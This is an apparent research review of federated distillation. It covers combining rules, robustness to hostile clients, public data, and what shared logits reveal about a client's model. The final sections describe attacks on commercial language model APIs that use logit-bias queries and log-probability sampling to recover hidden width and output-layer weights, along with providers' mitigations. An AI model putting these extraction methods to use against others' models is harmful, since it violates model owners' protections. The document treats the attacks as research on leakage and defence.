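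Clients with the same architecture could still average their weights. Liu and colleagues describe schemes that average weights within each architecture and logits across architectures, but these schemes require clients to reveal their weights.

Medjadji and colleagues let each client choose its own network in every round. In their method, FedKD-NAS, a client briefly trains several candidates that differ in depth, width and other features, and picks the one with the best balance between accuracy and computing cost. The clients share only predictions. The server combines these with the predictions of a fixed teacher model that it trained on public data. The results on CIFAR-10 depended on the starting network and on how the data were distributed:

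| Starting network and data | FedAvg | FedMD | FedKD-NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, IID | 77.0% | 71.9% | 69.2% |
| MobileNetV2, non-IID | 51.3% | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| ShuffleNetV2, IID | 67.9% | 65.1% | 73.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2, non-IID | 49.6% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

FedKD-NAS also reduced the clients' processor use by about a quarter with MobileNetV2. But its advantage over FedMD may come partly from the teacher, so these figures do not show how much the choice of architecture contributed. Weight averaging did badly on non-IID data in these results, unlike in Hossen and colleagues' results.

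Li (2025), in *Feature Distillation is the Better Choice for Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, argues that logits are a poor way to combine different architectures. In Li's tests of several existing distillation methods on CIFAR-10, accuracy improved quickly and steadily with identical networks, but with mixed networks it repeatedly rose and fell and never reached its best possible level. Li attributes this to differences in how architectures represent the same image internally, which bias their predictions in ways that averaging does not correct. Li's method instead matches embeddings, using a separate conversion layer for each architecture, and improved accuracy by up to 16.09%.

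The steady gains in FedMD and multi-headed distillation suggest that this instability can be avoided. In Li's experiments, the clients uploaded their models and the server merged them into a global model before distillation, so the results do not directly apply to clients that keep their own models. Matching embeddings would also require Hospital A to give the server either its model or a much more detailed output.

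### Language models with different tokenizers

A language model's classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Models with different architectures can share predictions directly if they use the same tokenizer, the rule that splits text into tokens. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, for example, clients with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models trained a common student model. When all the clients had the same architecture, averaging weights was again more accurate than sharing predictions.

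Models from different families often have different tokenizers, and *CSD* (2026) identifies two resulting problems. The models split the same text in different places, so their predictions do not line up, and they assign probabilities to different sets of tokens.

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FedMKT*, dealt with both problems in a federation of four small language models and a larger one on the server. *DeepFusion* (2026) describes their method as the first federated transfer between large and small language models. It aligns two models' predictions in two stages:

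1. For each token in one vocabulary, find the most similar token in the other. Similarity here is the minimum edit distance, the smallest number of character changes that turn one token into the other.
2. Split each public text with both tokenizers and find the best match between the two sequences. If LLaMa2 produces "util" and "ize" where Bloom produces "utilize", match the pair to the single token and use the table from the first stage to convert the prediction.

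The conversion is approximate. Suppose LLaMa2 gives "util" a probability of 0.5 and, after "util", gives "ize" a probability of 0.8. The probability of "utilize" is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the table converts "util" to "utilize", however, "utilize" gets 0.5, which includes probability that belongs to other words, such as "utilization".

FedMKT also filters what the models learn, so that a weak model cannot make the others worse on texts that they already handle better. The public texts come with correct answers, so each client can send the error of its prediction together with the logits. For each text, the server picks the client with the smallest error and learns from it only if that error is smaller than the server model's. Clients apply the same test to the predictions that the server sends back.

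Fan and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks. Averaging their results over the six question-answering tasks gives:

| Client's model | Private data only | FedMKT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-xlarge, 1.5 billion weights | 56.6% | 59.5% | 2.9 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 55.6% | 59.0% | 3.4 |
| Bloom, 1.1 billion | 52.2% | 54.9% | 2.6 |
| LLaMa2, 1.3 billion | 53.6% | 55.6% | 2.0 |

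Every client improved on every task. The small LLaMa2 gained the least, even though it has the same tokenizer as the server's model, a LLaMa2 with 7 billion weights, so converting between tokenizers does not seem to have been the main limit on the gains. The server's model rose from 55.4% before any training to 70.2%, close to the 73.2% it reached with pooled data.

Some of these gains may not come from collaboration, because FedMKT also trains the clients and the server on the correct answers to the public texts. The baseline clients trained only on their private data, and the baseline server had no training on these tasks. A comparison with models that trained on the public answers but exchanged no predictions would show how much the predictions added.

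More recent methods align tokens more carefully, mostly to train a single student outside federated learning. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) combines the probabilities of the tokens in each word, as in the calculation of 0.4 above, then divides the total among the other model's tokens for that word. *ACTD* (2026) lines up the texts by character position and matches each token to the first piece that the other tokenizer would produce. It can also combine several teachers with different tokenizers, which a federation would need.

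*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) compares predictions at the level of bytes, the units in which computers store text, and obtains exact targets for the student's whole vocabulary. In computer code, however, exact alignment can lead the student to copy how the teacher splits blank space instead of learning anything useful about the code.

CSD compares the probabilities that two models give to the same continuations of a text. It also works well when the teacher provides only its most probable tokens. In a test with Qwen and Llama models, using the top 128 tokens instead of the full vocabulary lowered the average score on five tasks by 0.74%, and using the top 16 lowered it by 1.74%. If this also held in a federation, it would remove most of the traffic from sharing language models' predictions. For 2,048 public inputs and GPT-2's vocabulary, sending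 16 tokens per input would take 0.25 MiB per round (4 bytes for each token's number and 4 for its score), compared with 98.2 MiB for all the logits at one byte each.

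## How do the public dataset and the combining rule affect accuracy?

When a server averages its clients' predictions, every client has an equal influence on the result for each public image, even if the image belongs to a class missing from that client's training data. Suppose Hospital A has no tuberculosis cases in its records, and its model is given an X-ray of a patient with tuberculosis. The model's probabilities have to add up to 1, and every private image used in training pushed its score for tuberculosis down. The model therefore assigns the X-ray to whichever class in its training data the image most resembles, often with high confidence. Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FedCC* that the server cannot correct such errors when the public images are unlabelled.

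Suppose Hospital A's logits for pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither are (6, 0, 0), while Hospitals B and C, which do treat tuberculosis, both send (0, 2, 0). The average of the logits is (2, 1.33, 0), so the consensus is pneumonia. If the hospitals convert their logits to probabilities first, Hospital A sends (0.995, 0.002, 0.002) and the other two send (0.107, 0.787, 0.107). The average is then (0.40, 0.53, 0.07), so the consensus is tuberculosis. Logits have no upper limit, but one hospital in three can shift an average probability by at most a third. Li and Wang did not expect the choice between logits and probabilities to matter much, but it changes the consensus on an X-ray like this one.

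Averaging probabilities also fails when most hospitals have no cases of the disease. If Hospital B also has no tuberculosis cases and sends (6, 0, 0), the average probability of pneumonia rises to 0.70.

### Giving some predictions more weight

DS-FL, the method by Itahara and colleagues that works without public labels, averages the clients' probabilities and then sharpens the result with a low-temperature softmax. This reduces the entropy of the consensus, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. At a temperature of 0.1, an average of (0.40, 0.53, 0.07) becomes (0.22, 0.77, 0.01). Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) write in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* that sharpening speeds up training and makes it more robust on non-IID data, where the clients' disagreements otherwise spread the average over several classes.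 Sharpening never changes which class comes first, so if the average favours the wrong class, the clients learn to predict that class with more confidence.

Another option is to give confident clients more influence. FedGEMS does this only after checking the clients' answers against the public labels. Without labels, the rule can reduce accuracy. Hospital A, for example, is the most confident of the three hospitals and the only one that is wrong. In *CRAD*, Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues (2026) call confidence a poor proxy for correctness when data differ from a model's training data.

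Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, instead estimate how familiar each public image is to each client. A client sets aside 20% of its private records and runs its model on them to see what its logits usually look like for each class it holds. It summarises them as a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell curves with one component per class. For a public image $x$, the log-likelihood $\ell_k(x)$ measures how well the logits of client $k$ fit this pattern, and a low value suggests that the client is guessing. The weight of each client's prediction is

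$$w_k(x) = \frac{\exp(\tau\, \ell_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \ell_j(x))}$$

With $\tau = 0$ this is the plain average. With $\tau = 1$, a few clients often received nearly all the weight, especially in early rounds, so Kovalchuk and colleagues also tested a smoothed version with $\tau = 0.25$. The next table applies the rules to the X-ray of the tuberculosis patient. It assumes a log-likelihood of −6 for a hospital that has seen the disease and −10 for one that has not, and lists the probabilities of pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither:

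| Combining rule | Only Hospital A has never seen tuberculosis | Hospitals A and B have never seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of logits | (0.61, 0.31, 0.08) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
| Average of probabilities | (0.40, 0.53, 0.07) | (0.70, 0.26, 0.04) |
| Sharpened average, temperature 0.1 | (0.22, 0.77, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01, 0.00) |
| Familiarity weights, $\tau = 0.25$ | (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) | (0.48, 0.45, 0.06) |
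| Familiarity weights, $\tau = 1$ | (0.11, 0.78, 0.11) | (0.14, 0.76, 0.10) |

Only the unsmoothed weights let Hospital C's prediction outweigh the other two when those hospitals have never seen the disease. Even these weights would fail if the X-ray happened to produce logits typical of pneumonia in Hospital A's model, because the X-ray would then look like a case from Hospital A's training data.

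Concentrating the weight on a few clients has a cost, which Kovalchuk and colleagues describe with a bound on the error of the consensus $\bar p(x)$. If $p^*(x)$ is the prediction of the best model that the clients could train on all their data, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar p(x) - p^*(x)\rVert^2 \le B^2 + \sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)\chi\big), \qquad \chi = \mathbb{E}\sum_k w_k(x)^2$$

$B$ is the systematic error that remains after weighting, such as a shared tendency to answer "pneumonia". $\sigma^2$ is the random error of a single client, and $\rho$ is the extent to which the clients' random errors coincide. Equal weights minimize $\chi$, at $1/M$ for $M$ clients, and so reduce random error the most. When only Hospital A is unfamiliar with tuberculosis, $\chi$ is 0.33 with equal weights, 0.38 with smoothed weights and 0.49 with unsmoothed ones. Uneven weights lower the total error if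 they reduce $B^2$ by more than they increase the random error through $\chi$.

Kovalchuk and colleagues also prove that a client training on the consensus comes within some error of the best model, and that this error shrinks as the consensus improves. Part of the error can remain even with a perfect consensus, because training on public images does not optimize exactly the same objective as training on everyone's private data. The proof assumes models of the same size and covers a single round, so it does not guarantee that accuracy improves from one round to the next.

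Their experiments fit the bound. Twenty clients with ResNet-18 networks each held images from only some of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the test covered all ten:

| Classes per client | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 21.7% | 41.9% | 56.8% | 65.3% | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| Familiarity weights, $\tau = 1$ | 39.5% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Familiarity weights, $\tau = 0.25$ | 38.3% | 61.0% | 67.5% | 71.4% | 73.9% | 75.0% |

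Weighting nearly doubled accuracy when each client had two classes but slightly reduced it when each had nine. On CIFAR-100, the plain average was already more accurate once clients had 50 of the 100 classes. The method has clients upload their Gaussian mixtures, which reveals which classes they hold. They could avoid this by computing $\ell_k(x)$ themselves and sending one extra number per image.

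### Letting clients abstain

Ye and colleagues let a client decline to answer by adding an "unknown" class. After training on its private records, each client labels the public images for itself. The label gives a share $s(x)$ to the class that its model considers most likely and the rest to "unknown":

$$s(x) = \frac{w_l - w_x}{w_l + w_u}$$

Here $w_l$ is the entropy of the model's output for a blank image, which indicates how many classes the model's default prediction is spread across. The term $w_u$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of classes that are rare or missing in the client's data, and $w_x$ is the entropy of the prediction for $x$, capped at $w_l$. If Hospital A has equal numbers of pneumonia and healthy patients but no tuberculosis patients, $w_l$ and $w_u$ are both about 0.69. If its model confidently predicts pneumonia for an X-ray, the label is "half pneumonia, half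 unknown". If the model gives its two classes nearly equal probability, the label is almost entirely "unknown".

The client then trains on its private records and these labels together, and sends its predictions to the server, including the probability of "unknown". For each image, the server weights each client's prediction by one minus that client's probability of "unknown". It then removes "unknown" from the combined prediction and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1.

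In a test with ten clients that each had a single CIFAR-10 class, FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy, while no other method, with or without weight sharing, exceeded 12.7%. Random guessing would give 10%. The advantage disappeared with mild skew, where FedCC reached 74.7% and the best weight-sharing method reached 76.6%.

The 67.3% is the accuracy of the clients' combined predictions, not of any one client's model. At the end of training, the clients upload their models to the server, which combines the models' predictions for each new image. To do this, Hospital A would have to give the server its model. If the hospitals kept their models and sent only predictions, they would have to show each new patient's X-ray to one another.

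Bilbeisi and colleagues rely on each client's record in each class. A client reports its accuracy $a$ on $n$ held-back images of a class, and its weight for that class is one divided by the variance of the estimate:

$$\tilde a = \frac{an+2}{n+4}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tilde a(1-\tilde a)}{n+4}$$

A hospital that recognised 90 of 100 tuberculosis X-rays gets about 12 times the weight of one that recognised 9 of 10. But a hospital that recognised none of 100 would get an even higher weight, because the weight depends on how certain the accuracy estimate is, not on how high the accuracy is. Bilbeisi and colleagues therefore first exclude clients that have too few images of the class or that deviate from a preliminary consensus more than the median client does. This excludes badly wrong clients as long as they are a minority. The reports also include the number of images each client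 has of each class.

### Faulty and hostile clients

Clients may send wrong predictions deliberately or because of a software fault. In FedAvg, a hostile client that knows the others' weights can set the average to any value by choosing its own weights. In *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) compared sharing weights with sharing predictions. FedAvg's accuracy collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise as their weights, while prediction sharing lost only a little accuracy when 45% of the clients agreed on a random label for each image.

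Roux and colleagues give two reasons. A hostile client can influence the server's model only through its training targets, and those targets are probabilities. If a fraction $\beta$ of the clients is hostile, the consensus is

$$\bar p = (1-\beta)\, p_{\text{honest}} + \beta\, p_{\text{hostile}}$$

Two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt 2$ apart, so the consensus moves by at most $\sqrt 2\,\beta$, and the error in the server's gradient grows in proportion to that shift. FedMD lacks this protection because its clients send raw logits. A hospital that sent (1000, 0, 0) for every X-ray would make the consensus pneumonia every time, unless the server converted the logits to probabilities before averaging.

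Better-planned attacks do more damage. In one, the hostile clients all assign probability 1 to the class that the honest clients consider least likely. In the other, they choose the class that is least similar to the honest clients' answer, for example "dog" for a picture of a ship. Roux and colleagues assumed that hostile clients cooperate and see the honest predictions before sending their own. They tested the attacks against several combining rules:

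- The geometric median is the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the clients' predictions.
- Cronus, a method by Chang and colleagues, looks for the direction in which the predictions for an image vary most. To shift an average without standing out, hostile clients have to lean the same way, which increases the variation in that direction. Cronus discards the 25% of predictions that are furthest out, repeats the calculation until half are left, and averages those.
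- ExpGuard, Roux and colleagues' own rule, scores how far each client deviates across all the public images. It lowers the client's weight accordingly and carries the weight over to the next round.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 9 hostile clients out of 20. With only honest clients, the plain average reached 87.7%.

| Hostile clients' choice | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
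|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random class | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| The least likely class | 73.4% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| The least similar class | 68.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% |

Hostile clients can get past ExpGuard by copying whichever honest client's prediction does the most harm for each image. On CIFAR-100, this reduced ExpGuard's accuracy to 46.4%, compared with 62.1% under the undisguised version of the same attack and 66.8% without hostile clients. The plain average performed slightly better than ExpGuard against disguised attacks.

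All of these tests used IID data, because a hostile client is harder to tell from an unusual one when the clients' data differ. If only one hospital in a federation has seen tuberculosis, its correct prediction is the outlier, and Cronus may discard it. *FedEMA-Distill* reports more stable training on strongly skewed data with up to 10–20% hostile clients. Its server takes the median of the probabilities for each class, or an average that excludes the extremes, and rescales the result. But a median also overrides a well-informed minority. If two hospitals have never seen tuberculosis and one has, the median gives pneumonia a probability of 0.995.

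### Accuracy on skewed data

Shi and colleagues, who mainly studied what a server can infer about clients' data, also compared the accuracy of FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus. They divided each dataset among ten clients at random, using a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter α controls the skew. At α = 10 the clients have similar mixtures of classes, and at α = 0.1 most of a client's records come from a few classes. The public data came from the same dataset as the private data, except in the second pair of rows:

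| Private data | α | Trained alone | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.59% | 76.61% | 71.31% | 70.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 22.75% | 60.55% | 45.01% | 42.24% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 10 | 53.24% | 72.34% | 69.54% | 68.42% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 0.1 | 23.31% | 49.89% | 43.55% | 43.43% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 10 | 39.31% | 67.72% | 64.21% | 62.92% |
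| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 0.1 | 20.45% | 41.02% | 38.48% | 37.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 78.80% | 88.68% | 87.96% | 87.62% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 19.58% | 80.62% | 52.45% | 56.34% |
| Purchase (tabular records) | 10 | 82.56% | 94.58% | 88.35% | 88.62% |
| Purchase (tabular records) | 0.1 | 52.18% | 91.80% | 72.55% | 67.34% |

Every method was more accurate than clients training alone, and the gains were usually largest where the data were most skewed. FedMD was the most accurate throughout, even though it has the simplest combining rule. This is probably because its clients, unlike those in DS-FL and Cronus, first train on public labels, which gives each client examples of every class. With CIFAR-100 as the public dataset, the public labels no longer matched the private task, and FedMD's lead over DS-FL at α = 0.1 shrank from 15.5 points to 6.3.

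The table is therefore weak evidence on whether a plain average is better than sharpening or filtering. A fairer comparison would give all three methods the same public training. All the clients for a given dataset also had the same architecture, so the figures do not show how well the methods work with mixed architectures.

The table also omits weight sharing. In *FedCD*, Li, Su and colleagues found FedMD less accurate than FedAvg at every level of skew on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, FedMD reached 82.3% at α = 10 and 70.7% at α = 0.1, compared with 94.6% and 80.6% for FedAvg. Medjadji and colleagues found the opposite on their non-IID data. The better choice evidently depends on the setup, so differences between hospitals' patients alone don't make prediction sharing a reliable way to raise accuracy.

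### When public images differ from private ones

Replacing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the public dataset lowered DS-FL's accuracy by only 1.5 points at α = 0.1 and 1.8 at α = 10. The clients could evidently learn from one another's predictions on images that belonged to none of their classes. FedMD's accuracy fell by 10.7 and 4.3 points because its public labels became less useful. Both datasets contain small colour photographs of everyday things, though, so these results don't show what would happen with a larger mismatch, such as hospitals using everyday photographs in place of X-rays.

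Xiao and Liu (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Federated Distillation with Domain-Aware Proxy*, studied models that have to work on data from a different source than their training data. Their method, which selects public data by domain, reached an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 80.6% for a version without public data.

The public dataset should also cover every class. *FedEMA-Distill* assumes that it does, as do Kovalchuk and colleagues. If the dataset includes no X-rays of tuberculosis, the hospitals can pass on what they know about the disease only through the small probabilities their models assign to it on other images. Hinton and colleagues' student network learned to recognise threes this way, but it had a single, well-trained teacher network.

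Few researchers have measured how much mismatch between the public data and the clients' data a federation can tolerate. In a 2026 review of 51 studies, Freire and colleagues found that 43 link better public data to better results, but only 14 support this with an experiment that varies the data or a measured correlation. Just 8 explicitly deal with public data from outside the clients' domain. The review concludes that ordinary public datasets work tolerably as skew increases but fail when it becomes extreme. For a hospital, the choice of public images affects both accuracy and how well the server can copy its model.

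### Replacing missing public data

Researchers have published collections of chest X-rays, such as ChestX-ray14, but for a rare disease there may be no suitable dataset that hospitals can legally share. Freire and colleagues describe several ways to produce artificial records instead:

| Technique | Studies | How it works | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 13 | One network produces records and another tries to tell them from real ones | Unstable training; may memorise private records |
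| Diffusion model | 3 | A network learns to turn noise into an image step by step | Slow to generate images |
| Autoencoder | 3 | A network compresses records into short codes and learns to rebuild them | May fail to train properly |
| Deep inversion | 1 | An algorithm adjusts random noise until a trained model assigns it to a chosen class and its internal statistics look normal | High cost per image; little variety |

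None of these methods alone makes an artificial record harmless. A GAN trained on Hospital A's patient records could reproduce one of them. Deep inversion uses statistics stored inside the trained model, so the server could run it on Hospital A's model only if it had that model.

In the review, 39 of the 51 studies (77%) used generated, synthetic or hybrid data. Of these, 22 trained a generator, 14 used other artificial data, such as altered or condensed records, and 3 combined approaches. Freire and colleagues take this as confirming that the field is moving away from public datasets, but their selection favoured such studies. Abstracts had to contain "proxy", "GAN", "diffusion", "synthetic data" or a similar term, so one that mentioned only a "public dataset" would not have matched. They also left out preprint servers, and they included methods that share predictions alongside weights as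 well as methods that share predictions instead of weights. They acknowledge that the search missed at least two relevant works. The 77% therefore applies to published research on how to supply the shared data, and the share among all prediction-sharing methods may well be lower.

All 51 studies report better accuracy than weight averaging, but the comparison by Li and colleagues shows that this does not always hold. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because no study released all its artificial data and only two released any of what was needed to recreate them.

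Other methods need no shared data, but their clients send models again. In Bilbeisi and colleagues' method, each client gives its complete model to all the others, which run it on their own private records and learn from its predictions. *FedeKD* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026) reveals less. Each client trains a small additional network to imitate its private model and uploads only the small network's weights. The server averages these networks, and each client distils the average back into its private model, giving less weight to records on which the two models disagree strongly. Hospital A could keep its own model and its choice of architecture, but the server would receive a smaller network trained to imitate that model.

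## What stays secret about a client's model?

Weights are only one of the things that a model's owner may want to protect. Hospital A might also regard its network's architecture, its training methods and its collection of labelled X-rays as assets, and its clinics pay for the model's diagnoses rather than its weights. With three or more hospitals in FedMD, the server and the other hospitals learn different amounts about each:

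| What the owner may want to protect | What the server learns | What the other hospitals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Too little to determine them | Too little to determine them |
| Architecture | The list of classes, and sometimes the width of the last hidden layer | The list of classes |
| Training recipe | The agreed steps, and how the predictions change between rounds | The agreed steps |
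| Behaviour | The model's scores on the public images | The average of all the hospitals' scores |
| Value of the private data | Whatever a model can learn from those scores | Whatever a model can learn from the average |

In a federation of two, each hospital can calculate its partner's scores from the consensus and therefore learns as much as the server.

### Why predictions don't determine the weights

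Many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. In the tiny network from the earlier example, with $w_1 = 1$ and $v_1 = 2$, doubling $w_1$ and halving $v_1$ leaves the output unchanged, because it depends only on their product. Two outputs, $f(1) = 2$ and $f(-1) = 3$, are enough to predict how this network responds to every input, but not to determine its weights.

For a larger network, a table of predictions doesn't even determine how the model behaves on other inputs. The logits for 5,000 X-rays in three classes give the server 15,000 equations for the 11.1 million unknown weights of a ResNet-18, and many sets of weights satisfy them all but give different answers on other X-rays. Later rounds add more equations, but the weights change between rounds. A small network with many classes can produce more predictions than it has weights, but its exact weights would still be undetermined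 because its units can be rescaled and reordered without changing the predictions.

Researchers have extracted almost exact equivalents of some small networks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that submit slightly different inputs and measure how the outputs change. A server that receives predictions only on ordinary public images cannot do this, but one that chooses the images could try.

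Carlini and colleagues also distinguish two aims of model stealing: an accurate copy, which performs as well as the original on some task, and a faithful copy, which gives the same outputs on all inputs. Neither requires the original weights, so keeping them secret does not by itself prevent the server from building a competitor to Hospital A's model. It does prevent the server from inspecting the model or training it further.

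### What the hospitals have to pass on

Prediction sharing has to transfer some of a model's behaviour. If the predictions of Hospital A's model didn't affect the consensus, Hospitals B and C could learn nothing from Hospital A. The server receives Hospital A's scores separately and could use them as training targets for a substitute model. How well the substitute imitates Hospital A's model would depend on the public images and the kind of scores.

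The same transfer reduces the commercial value of Hospital A's data. Suppose the hospital spent years collecting and labelling X-rays of a rare disease. If a competitor's model learns to recognise the disease from the consensus, the competitor gets part of the benefit without collecting the cases, even if it learns nothing about any individual patient. Leaving the federation later would not remove what the other models have already learned.

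The training recipe is easier to keep private. Li and Wang don't require participants to share hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the size of each step. Everyone knows the shared parts of the recipe, including the initial training on public data. In *The Federation Strikes Back*, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out that weight sharing gives the server the advantage of following each client's progress. The server in FedMD can also do this by comparing each hospital's predictions with the public labels. It can see how quickly the model improves, but not which settings caused the improvement.

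### How logits can reveal a layer's width

Most classifiers calculate their logits from the last hidden layer in a single linear step. If this layer has $d$ units, and $h(x)$ lists their outputs for an image $x$, the logits are

$$z(x) = W h(x) + b$$

For $C$ classes, $W$ is a table of weights with $C$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b$ contains one constant per class, called a bias. With $n$ public images, the server can arrange the logits in a table $Z$ with one row per image:

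$$Z = H W^\top + \mathbf{1} b^\top$$

$H$ contains the hidden layer's outputs, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds the same biases to every row. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows of which none can be made by scaling and adding the others. Each row of $HW^\top$ is a combination of the $d$ rows of $W^\top$, so its rank is at most $d$. Adding $b$ to every row raises the rank by at most one. Therefore

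$$\operatorname{rank}(Z) \le \min(n,\, C,\, d+1)$$

Suppose a three-class model had only one unit in its last hidden layer, with weights (2, 1, 0) and biases (0, 0, 1):

| Unit's output | Logits without biases | Logits with biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 1) |
| 3 | (6, 3, 0) | (6, 3, 1) |

Without biases, every row is a multiple of (2, 1, 0), so the rank is 1. With biases, the rank is 2, because the third row equals twice the second minus the first. A model with more hidden units could produce rows that don't fit this pattern.

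For real models, the server can learn the width only if it has more than $d+1$ images and more than $d+1$ classes. With 5,000 public images, the limits are:

| Model | Width $d$ | Classes | Highest possible rank | What that rank reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 1,000 | 513 | The width is 512 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 1,000 | 513 | The width is 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,000 | The width is at least 999 |
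| ResNet-18 | 512 | 10 | 10 | The width is at least 9 |

The hospitals' three-class models therefore reveal almost nothing about their architecture this way. Even with 1,000 classes, the width doesn't distinguish a ResNet-18 from the deeper ResNet-34.

Rounding errors complicate the calculation because they make nearly every row slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore look at the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction. The method can underestimate the width of a model that doesn't use all of it. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it measured 757 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

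Sending probabilities instead of logits doesn't hide the width. The server can take their logarithms and subtract each row's average, which recovers the logits apart from a constant in each row, and the rank is still at most $d+1$. Averaging several clients' logits helps, because the rank of the consensus can be as high as the sum of their widths plus one. For three ResNet-18 clients this is 1,537, more than the 1,000 classes. The clients that receive the consensus therefore can't work out one another's widths from it, although the server still can from the predictions each client sends.

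The server can also use the table to calculate $WG$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix and $G$ is an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix. It cannot find $W$ itself from the logits, because replacing $W$ with $WG$ and $h(x)$ with $G^{-1}h(x)$ would produce the same logits.

### Measuring commercial language models

Language models have far more classes than hidden units, so this leak affects almost all of them. In March 2024, two groups showed that customers could exploit it through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model.

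Carlini and colleagues first explained their method with a hypothetical API that returns every logit, although they knew of no commercial service that did so. Prediction sharing normally gives the server this access, since a FedMD client sends it a table of every logit.

Commercial APIs returned log-probabilities for only about five tokens, but also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens' logits. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ pushes it into the top five. If $R$ is a reference token with no bias, and $y$ stands for the returned log-probabilities, the original difference is

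$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Repeating this for four tokens at a time recovers all the logits for one prompt, relative to the reference token. Carlini and colleagues did this for enough prompts to find the following widths:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output layer, up to $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |

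OpenAI confirmed that the results were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 from nearly 6,000 outputs, but judged 4,096 more likely because faulty outputs raise the measured width and designers usually choose powers of two. Known language models of that width had about 7 billion weights. The total could be much higher if gpt-3.5-turbo is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

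These attacks stop at the output layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend theirs to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear. Finlayson and colleagues note that knowing the width doesn't let a competitor recover the output layer's weights or improve its own model. The leak is a reason for an owner not to promise that the architecture stays secret, but it is much less serious than having the model's behaviour copied.

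### What providers have changed

OpenAI and Google modified their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A customer noticed in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that from 3 March 2024 the bias still influenced which token the model produced but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. That change blocks the calculation above.

It doesn't block every version, because an attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model produces that token, then calculate its logit from the bias required. The best method of this kind took Carlini and colleagues 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could also see the log-probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, still considered OpenAI's APIs open to this approach.

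Sources disagree about how restricted current APIs are. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that most providers now return only the log-probability of the token produced and don't allow logit biases. But OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still lists both logit bias and up to 20 log-probabilities per position, though support varies by model. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

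Ellis and colleagues found that an attacker can estimate a model's width even from one log-probability at a time. Their method, NightVision, samples repeatedly from unusual prompts that spread the model's predictions over many tokens. It keeps the tokens that appear for every prompt and calculates the width from their log-probabilities. On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average, and 4 were exact. The method also estimated the number of layers and weights from the delay before the first token, with errors of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion weights. It needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, so the restrictions have at least made the attack much more laborious.

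A server in a federation doesn't need to make this effort. If a client with GPT-2 Small sends all its logits for 2,048 public inputs, the server can measure the model's effective width of 757 in one round. That many inputs would be too few for a model with a width of 4,096, and the server could combine several rounds only if the output layer stayed the same between them.

The logits can also reveal which public model a client started from. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's outputs fit a pattern set by its output layer, and that this pattern differs between models and even between versions of the same model. If a client adapts a public language model without changing the output layer, the server can identify the original by comparing the client's logits with those of known models, which would disclose part of the training recipe.

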